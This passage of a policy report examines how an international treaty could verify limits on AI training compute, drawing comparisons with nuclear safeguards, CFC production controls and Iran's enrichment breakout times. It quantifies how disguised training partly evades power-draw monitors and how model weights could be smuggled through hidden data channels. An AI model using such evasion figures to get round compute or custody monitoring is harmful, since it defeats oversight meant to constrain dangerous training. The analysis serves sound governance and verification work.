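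| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking, but no consent | Already exists, with uncertain results |

Several weak layers can add up to a strong system. If each of the six layers had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a violator would escape all of them about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6). In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. For example, a violator who used a small, loyal staff would weaken both the whistleblower and interview layers, and probably the intelligence layer too.

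Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of research. They thought inspectors with enough access to the site could often make up for the missing technology.

### Records made by the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which model. Developers released a limited version of these certificates in 2023.

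A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they keep secret from each other. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot is a working example, but everyone involved was cooperating, whereas under a treaty the government holding the chips might want to break their security.

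Hackers have often defeated this kind of protection. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of it in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A chip could also count its own operations, which would measure training compute directly. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. It cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that chips with it would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would come into wide use sometime between 2032 and 2034.

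### Taps on the network

A tap on the cables between chips could record a sample of the data the chips exchange, and inspectors could compare that sample with the declared work. But some of the fastest connections are built into the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware before anyone could tap every connection.

Tapping the cables that connect the site to the outside world would be easier. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for this but have not built it. The device would calculate a hash of all data entering or leaving the site. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. The verifier could then pick some hashes at random and require the owner to send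 the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's signals, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

The device is meant to stop the owner from sending a finished model out of the building through the cables, but it would not prevent a secret training run inside. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

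Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that ordinary training requires. Dividing a site this way would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would have to be tighter to stop training methods that already work over the internet.

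### Re-running part of the training

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using them to check a declared training run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a few segments between checkpoints.

The owner first gives the inspectors hashes of the checkpoints and of the data used in each segment of training. The inspectors then pick segments at random. For each one, they load the starting checkpoint, repeat the training steps on the same data and compare the result with the ending checkpoint. Small rounding differences between chips can keep the two from matching exactly, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) allows an error that is small relative to how far the model's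 weights moved during the segment.

The owner must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) chooses them using a random number generated only after the owner hands over the hashes, such as one from the next entry in a public blockchain. *OVIG* (2026) also ties the chain of checkpoints to the declared starting model and the finished one, so the owner cannot submit segments from an unrelated run.

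Suppose a run has *N* segments, *k* of them are false, and the inspectors check *n*. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …, with *n* fractions in the product

If 2 of 10 segments are false and the inspectors check 3, they have a 47 percent chance of missing both (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) and a 53 percent chance of catching the owner. The next table gives the chances for a run of 1,000 segments.

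| Segments checked | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is good at catching an owner who invents a large part of a training run to free up chips for something else, but poor at catching one who slips a little forbidden data into a single segment. When a run is long, the number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the run's length. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1 percent of records, however many records there are.

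The checks take a lot of computing. Repeating 100 of 1,000 segments takes a tenth as much computing as the original run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that would take 1,000 H100s about a month.

The percentages also assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment, but an owner might be able to fake a training history that leads to the same finished model. Choi and colleagues add tests that need less computing, so inspectors can apply them to every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the weights or in the model's error rate. Baker and colleagues still list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

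Inspectors would also need the model, the data and the code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the segments on a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, and the owner would let little more than a pass or fail result leave the room, much like the information barriers proposed for warheads. Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster as work still to be done.

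### Power meters

Re-running the declared work confirms it but cannot reveal a job the owner left out. Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could look for undeclared jobs by measuring the data center's electricity use.

Chips already report their power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings, taken once a second, to recognize training. The method was 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but it detected only 43 percent of cases with the disguise that was hardest to detect among those tested. The chips' owner could also falsify the readings, because they pass through software the owner controls.

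A separate sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. A program then distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy from the current alone, including for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power while it updates the weights.

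Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The program caught each of three disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. A fourth disguise hid small updates among long stretches of inference, and the program caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

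Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once.

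The method depends on an honest reference recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data could make the program miss one kind of hidden training entirely, with no extra alarms to warn the inspectors. He used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the method against an owner who adjusts the disguise until the alarms stop.

Measuring how much extra work a chip did is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An owner who declares 100 trillion of these operations can therefore justify using up to 219 joules. If the declared work takes only 110 joules, the remaining 109 could power about 214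 trillion hidden 8-bit operations, which can take as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule each.

The chip also needs time for the hidden work. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42 percent of the time, leaving 58 percent free. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work could equal 0.58 × 2, or 1.16, times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. A real cheat might not reach this upper bound, but a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy still hid 0.41 of capacity.

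With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, the bound fell to 0.059. That may still be too much under a low limit. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s, the owner could hide 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known sites to keep working as limits fall, because inspectors would watch each chip individually. Power meters alone do not justify that expectation, since a small error on each chip adds up across a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to make the owner switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm.

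### People who know

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited for work on its GPT-4 model and 1,254 credited for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 percent. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance would be 18 percent. Teams may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

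Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence, because people cannot report a false statement they have never seen. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence a particular employee. Routine interviews could also reveal a violation if employees who had agreed on a false story inadvertently contradicted one another. But nobody knows how well these measures would work in a country that watches its engineers closely and punishes their families.

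Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspect's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, and other governments may refuse to believe the accusation.

### Model weights

Even if inspectors knew everything about a training run, they would not know where the finished model went. A model with 72 billion weights, the size of the one Templar trained, takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It fits on a portable drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, typical at the edge of a data center, can send it in about 12 seconds. Copying the model gives off no heat or radiation that an outsider could measure.

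| | Stored warhead | Gas already released | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Only from a few meters away, or tens of meters at best | Yes, in air samples | No |
| Can the owner make another cheaply? | No, each needs scarce uranium or plutonium | No, a factory has to make every ton | Yes, in seconds |
| Can inspectors confirm that it is gone? | Yes, for each warhead they watch being dismantled | Partly, as concentrations in the air fall | No, because another copy may exist |

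Nobody can recover CFCs from the air, but scientists noticed new CFC-11 emissions using measurements from stations thousands of kilometers away. No such measurement exists for a leaked model. An owner can delete a file in front of inspectors, but this doesn't show whether other copies exist. A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but changing a single weight in a copy gives it a different hash.

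Inspectors can still check custody, meaning who holds the weights and whether they have left a secure site. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model inside one data center and then monitoring that site closely. Inspectors would have to search people for drives and monitor the cables. Monitoring the cables is difficult because a working model sends out data all day. If a site sent its users 400 gigabytes of text a day and a cheat could hide other data in 1 percent of it, the 144-gigabyte file would leave in 36 days. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device partly to block such hidden channels, for instance by changing the timing of the data and rewriting unused parts of its addressing information.

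Inspectors could also check how a model is used by drawing a random sample of a site's recorded answers and running the declared model on the same questions to see whether it produces similar ones. Baker and colleagues also describe encrypting the weights so that only chips with built-in monitoring could unlock them, which might show every use of the model. This would require the secure chips that manufacturers have not yet built, and it would have to start before anyone made an unprotected copy. It would not work for models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can already download.

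## Watching the few producers: CFC makers, enrichment plants and chip fabs

Inspectors might be able to count the chips used to train AI models, because very few factories make them, though they cannot count copies of the models themselves. CFCs also once came from a few companies, and only a few states can enrich uranium. In each case, inspectors can learn more at the factory than by searching for the product after it has spread.

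### The CFC makers

*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) reports that less than 2 percent of CFCs escaped during manufacture. The rest escaped mainly during use and disposal, but the users were too scattered to monitor. Only a few of the many countries that used CFCs also made them.

CFC manufacturers already pooled figures on their own output. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies that made the two main CFCs, including one that had stopped in 1977. The companies sent their figures to an accounting firm, which published the totals without checking the figures.

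Those companies made about 638,000 tons in 1981, or 84 percent of the estimated world total. The association guessed most of the remainder by assuming that Soviet output had kept growing by 18 percent a year after 1975, the last year with published figures. It also assumed that Eastern Europe made 15 percent as much as the Soviet Union, and that China made none. If Soviet and Eastern European output had instead stayed at its 1975 level, the world total would have been about 75,000 tons, or 10 percent, lower.

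DuPont was by far the largest producer. It supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. According to McDonald's figures, plants in the European Community made half of the reporting companies' output in 1986, and American plants made another 32 percent. Stevenson Kellogg Ernst & Whinney (1988) reported that Canada had only two producers, subsidiaries of DuPont and Allied.

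With so few companies, a government can give each one its own limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still lists the American baseline allowances for CFC-11, including 32,054 tons for DuPont and 22,684 for Allied-Signal. An inspector can then compare a company's output with its deliveries:

unexplained output = production − deliveries − additions to stock − recorded losses

The same accounts would work for AI chips. Suppose a factory finishes 100,000 chips in three months, ships 85,000, adds 10,000 to its stock and scraps 5,000 as faulty. These figures add up, but if only 3,000 of the scrapped chips were really faulty, someone has 2,000 working chips that are recorded as scrap. If those chips match H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to check the scrap as well.

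Competitors may also notice a violation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont supported international limits partly because CFCs had become barely profitable and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. A company that had spent heavily on substitutes stood to lose sales to anyone still making cheap CFCs, so it had a reason to watch for violators and report them.

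Having few producers can also make governments more secretive. If a country has two CFC makers and publishes its total, each maker can subtract its own output to learn the other's. McDonald notes that the United Nations at first kept the production figures it received under the treaty strictly confidential, so outsiders still relied on the industry's own totals.

### Enrichment plants

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3 and 5 percent for a power station and to about 90 percent for a weapon. A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, but that requires a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel.

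Fourteen states are known to have built uranium enrichment plants, at roughly two dozen sites, not counting plants they have since abandoned. Eight of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The other six are Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025. Four companies sell nearly all the enriched uranium that power stations use: Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, China's CNNC and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners.

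Two dozen sites are few enough to inspect. A permanent post of 30 people at each, like the one at the Votkinsk missile factory, would need about 720 inspectors in total. But IAEA inspectors do not have access to every site, because nuclear-armed states choose which of their plants to open and North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

### Chip factories

In an advanced AI chip, a logic chip does the calculations and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply the data. Advanced packaging joins them on a shared base. Most manufacturers print the finest patterns on logic chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, each about the size of a bus. ASML, the only company that sells them, delivered 44 in 2024.

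| Product | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Main CFCs, 1981 | 19 reporting companies, plus producers in the Soviet bloc and India |
| Enriched uranium, 2026 | 14 states, at roughly two dozen sites |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC of Taiwan, about 90 percent; Samsung and Intel, most of the rest |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale |
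| EUV machines | ASML of the Netherlands |
| Carbon dioxide from fuel | Over a billion vehicles, and millions of boilers, furnaces and power stations |

The packaging line may be the best place to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production, but over 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging. Nearly everything inspectors saw on the packaging line would be for AI, while at a logic factory they would have to separate AI chips from processors for phones and laptops.

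Inspectors would also have to allow for the delay between making chips and shipping them. According to Epoch AI, factories make the logic chips about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package them about 8 weeks before. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 37,500 wafers (the disks that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a month at the end of 2025. At that rate of growth, inspectors who compared packaging and shipments in the same week would find about 10 percent more chips packaged than shipped, even if none were missing. The capacity figures are estimates, because TSMC does not publish them.

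Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are so few factories to close. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

A producer that cooperates can still miss a violation. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC logic chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these chips through other companies. TSMC had an accurate count of the chips it made, but did not know who would end up with them. It also had less reason than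 DuPont to look for violations, because it was paid for every chip.

### Counting fuel instead of chimneys

All the carbon in fossil fuel passes through a mine or a well before it reaches exhaust pipes, which are too numerous to inspect individually. In 2009 the economist Gilbert Metcalf and the law professor David Weisbach estimated that the United States could tax about 80 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 businesses, including coal mines and oil refineries. A verifier could count fuel at the same places.

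The best place to count differs by fuel. The United States has roughly 900,000 working oil and gas wells but only about 130 refineries, so oil is easier to measure at the refinery. Coal is usually best measured at the mine, but China alone has more than 4,000 coal mines. China later found gaps in its coal statistics, and they were largest for small companies. Counting at the mine would be no more reliable than those statistics unless inspectors could check the mines' own records.

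Ports are easier to observe. A large coal ship carries about 170,000 tons, which will release roughly 415,000 tons of carbon dioxide when burned, and foreign satellites can follow the ship from port to port. But only about a sixth of the world's coal is traded between countries. China mines more than half of all coal and burns nearly all of it at home, so counting coal at ports would miss most of what the largest user burns.

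Counting fuel would therefore restore part of the advantage, mainly for oil and for countries that import most of their fuel. Carbon dioxide from fuel makes up roughly three-fifths of greenhouse gas emissions. A fuel count would not measure methane leaks, nitrous oxide from fields or the carbon that forests absorb, which are also the least certain parts of an inventory. It would also provide little information about who burned the fuel, which matters because countries currently report emissions from the fuel they burn, not the fuel they export.

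### CFC production spreads

CFC production had begun to spread before the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the 1978 US ban on most CFC spray cans, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. McDonald's figures show output growing by less than 2 percent in both the United States and the European Community between 1986 and 1987. Output at the reporting companies' plants elsewhere grew by 36 percent, from 139,000 to 189,000 tons.

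The treaty then moved more production to developing countries by giving them later deadlines. DuPont made CFCs in both rich and developing countries between 1988 and 1995, according to Smith (1998). By the late 1990s China was the largest producer, with a few dozen plants, many of them small. India had four producers.

A small plant can make CFC-11 from two common industrial chemicals, which helps explain how secret production could resume in China in the 2010s. One of the two, carbon tetrachloride, comes mainly from larger chemical plants that produce it alongside other chemicals. China's government tightened its monitoring of those plants after the CFC-11 case. A verifier may find fewer producers one step earlier in the supply chain, even if many factories can carry out the last step.

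### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Until about 1970, only the first five nuclear powers enriched uranium on an industrial scale, and most of them used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more often, so each barrier enriches the gas very little and a plant needs thousands in a row. The first large plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had a building about 800 meters long. A later French plant used as much electricity as three nuclear reactors could supply.

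A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. It uses about one-fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same enrichment. Making one bomb's worth of uranium takes roughly 12.5 million kilowatt-hours by diffusion and 250,000 by centrifuge. Over a year, that averages 1.4 megawatts for diffusion and less than 30 kilowatts for centrifuges, about as much as 30 H100s use. France closed its last diffusion plant in 2012, and the United States did so in 2013.

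A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in a building where workers had once made reactor fuel. Foreign satellites had photographed the building many times, but the images could not show what was inside.

Centrifuge designs also spread more easily than diffusion plants. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s, his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It ordered parts from ordinary workshops, including one in Malaysia, so a verifier who watched only the known enrichment plants would have missed the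 network.

Western intelligence agencies had been following Khan's network for years. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship in Italy that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. The IAEA found that the network had stored sensitive designs as computer files, and it could not establish who else had copies.

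But designs and parts were not enough. Libya bought them for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up. The number of states with enrichment plants has grown from five to 14 in more than half a century, so the expertise has spread slowly. Small centrifuge plants are a more immediate problem for inspectors, because a state that already has the expertise can build one in secret.

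### China's own chips

China is trying to make every part of an AI chip at home, largely because of American export restrictions. SMIC, its leading manufacturer, makes advanced logic chips without EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips. Chinese companies are also developing high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

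China's output of AI chips is uncertain. Its statistics office counted more than 450 billion chips in 2024, but that total includes simple ones for washing machines and cars. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because they included processors that Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading AI processor in 2026.

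Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with the proposed limits. Huawei's 910C processor is rated at about 80 percent of the speed of an H100. At 40 percent utilization, 200,000 of them could together perform 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours.

Despite this growth, SMIC's factories are few and well known. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips is currently infeasible, because it would be too large and complex. But the growth does change whose cooperation a verifier needs. If every advanced chip depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, their governments can restrict China's supply without its consent. Once China can supply itself, only inspectors it admits can count its output.

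Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes these bottlenecks more likely to loosen before governments reach an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that chips able to monitor themselves securely may take about as long to develop and spread as production will stay concentrated. Governments could count chips at the factory much sooner, since that does not require a new kind of chip.

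### What producers have already sold

Inspectors who watch factories learn nothing about goods shipped before monitoring began. How much this matters depends on how long the goods last and what their owners can do with them.

The old stock of CFCs was large but of little use to anyone trying to cheat. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that by the end of 1981 the reporting companies had sold 894,000 tons of CFC-11 for insulating foam, and that 512,000 tons of it, nearly two years of their production, were still in the foam. Owners could not easily sell the gas in a foam wall, so the treaty could leave this stock uncounted.

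Existing bomb material is a far more serious gap. The world has roughly 1,240 tons of highly enriched uranium and 560 tons of separated plutonium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, the stocks are enough for about 100,000 bombs. They also last almost indefinitely, since plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to decay by half.

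Even the owners of plutonium cannot account for all of it. In a 1996 history of its plutonium, the United States reported that it had made or acquired 111.4 tons, but from its records it could not account for 2.8 tons, enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Most of this was probably measurement error and material stuck in pipes, but an inspector could not rule out a hidden stock of that size from the records alone. Physicists can check past production by measuring changes in the graphite of old reactors, but for a large stockpile, an error of a few percent would still amount to enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs.

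This gap has helped to block a treaty. Governments have discussed a ban on producing new material for nuclear weapons since the 1990s. Inspectors could verify such a ban partly by watching enrichment plants. Pakistan has blocked negotiations in Geneva since 2009, objecting that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks.

AI chips fall between these cases. Their owners can use them immediately, but the chips wear out. Suppose a government hides a million H100s when an agreement begins, and inspectors at the factories stop it from getting replacements. If 5 percent fail each year, about 600,000 would still work after ten years. If the government could link them, it could reach even the highest proposed limit on training, 10^27 FLOP, in about seven weeks.

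## Detecting a violation before it pays off

Finding a violation helps only if governments still have time to stop it. An agreement passes this test when

detection delay + response time < breakout time

Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a forbidden weapon. If inspectors notice after one month, and other governments need six months to agree on sanctions and make them effective, the sanctions start to work five months before the weapon is finished. If the state needs only three months, the sanctions come too late. An agreement that can't stop a violation in time can still work if a successful cheat would gain so little that the other parties could live with it.

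Responding to a violation can take longer than detecting it. An Iranian exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. In a 1961 essay, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé warned that a government may cheat even when it expects to be caught, if it expects a weak response.

### The IAEA's deadlines

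The IAEA plans its inspections around how much material a bomb takes and how quickly a state could turn that material into bomb parts. It measures the material in significant quantities, each equal to 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded," and allows for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires.

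| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times in the middle column assume that the state has already built its workshops, practiced on substitute metals and made every other part of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that, under those assumptions, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. But for metal, the one-month detection goal is at least three times as long as the conversion time. A well-prepared state could take the metal the day after an inspection and finish the parts weeks before the next one. Cameras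 and seals can reveal a theft sooner, but only if inspectors can check them.

The IAEA reaches its overall conclusion about each state only about once a year (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). It can report an urgent problem sooner, but governments then have to decide how to respond.

### The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* gives their length as 15 years, though some limits were due to end sooner. American officials said the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to enrich uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

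This claim can be checked with the standard measure of enrichment effort, the separative work unit (SWU):

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity is 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making it from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 6,060 kilograms of feed. The work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or 5,360 SWU.

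The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Each could do about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, or roughly 4,550 in total, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take 14 months. Iran could also keep a stock of low-enriched uranium containing about 203 kilograms of uranium. Using it would have reduced the work needed by about 940 SWU and the time to a little under 12 months, close to the official figure.

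A larger or more enriched stock shortens the time much further. The table gives the work for one significant quantity with the same centrifuges:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 percent uranium-235) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67 percent, the deal's limit | 840 kg | 1,460 | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20 percent | 136 kg | 340 | 4 weeks |
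| Enriched to 60 percent | 43 kg | 86 | 1 week |

The last step is short because centrifuges have to process tons of natural uranium at the start but only kilograms at the end. By the time uranium reaches 60 percent, more than 98 percent of the work is over. (The table assumes that the waste contains 0.3, 0.7, 2 and 5 percent uranium-235 respectively. It leaves out the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment.)

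The one-year figure also assumed that Iran would not reinstall the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it had put into monitored storage. Reinstalling and running 5,000 of them would have nearly halved the time, but inspectors would probably have noticed the work.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. By late 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less. It would probably have needed several more months, or over a year, to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. Negotiators had nevertheless focused on enrichment because inspectors can watch enrichment plants, while engineers could assemble a bomb in a secret workshop.

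### Natanz, Fordow and the missing stockpile

Iran had been building its Natanz plant for about two years when exiles exposed it. The rules that applied to Iran then normally required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building one in secret was not in itself a violation. Iran had also run secret enrichment experiments, which did violate the rules.

The second plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, four days before American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence agencies had been watching it. Iran said it began the project in 2007, though satellite images suggested earlier work at the site. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. With first-generation machines, it would have needed two years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, or just over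 six months from low-enriched uranium.

Exiles and intelligence agencies exposed both plants in time, before either had begun enriching. But routine inspections had not found them, and two discovered plants are little evidence of how long a better-hidden one might stay secret.

Iran's known stock of enriched uranium was much easier to monitor until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before then, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and would probably have noticed missing uranium within days. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That is enough for ten bombs at 43 kilograms each, which matches the number in NDTV's *UN watchdog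 unable to verify Iran's near weapons-grade uranium stock in months*.

By November 13, 2026, inspectors had not checked that stock for 17 months, although they aim to check it every month. The Business Times reports that they could not verify its condition or location, and did not know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels was. They had recently visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Satellite images had shown regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the 60 percent enriched uranium, but the images could not show whether any vehicle carried it away.

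Another enrichment plant may be somewhere in those tunnels. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

None of this shows that Iran is making a bomb. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, so it may need longer now than in 2024. But outsiders cannot calculate how much longer without knowing how many working centrifuges Iran has, and in February 2021 the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make them. A hidden plant with only 174 of Iran's newer IR-6 machines, at perhaps 5 SWU a year each, would need about six years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but about five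 weeks if it started from the 60 percent stock.

On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return to its bombed nuclear sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes on those sites (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026).

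### Why ozone and climate agreements can tolerate delay

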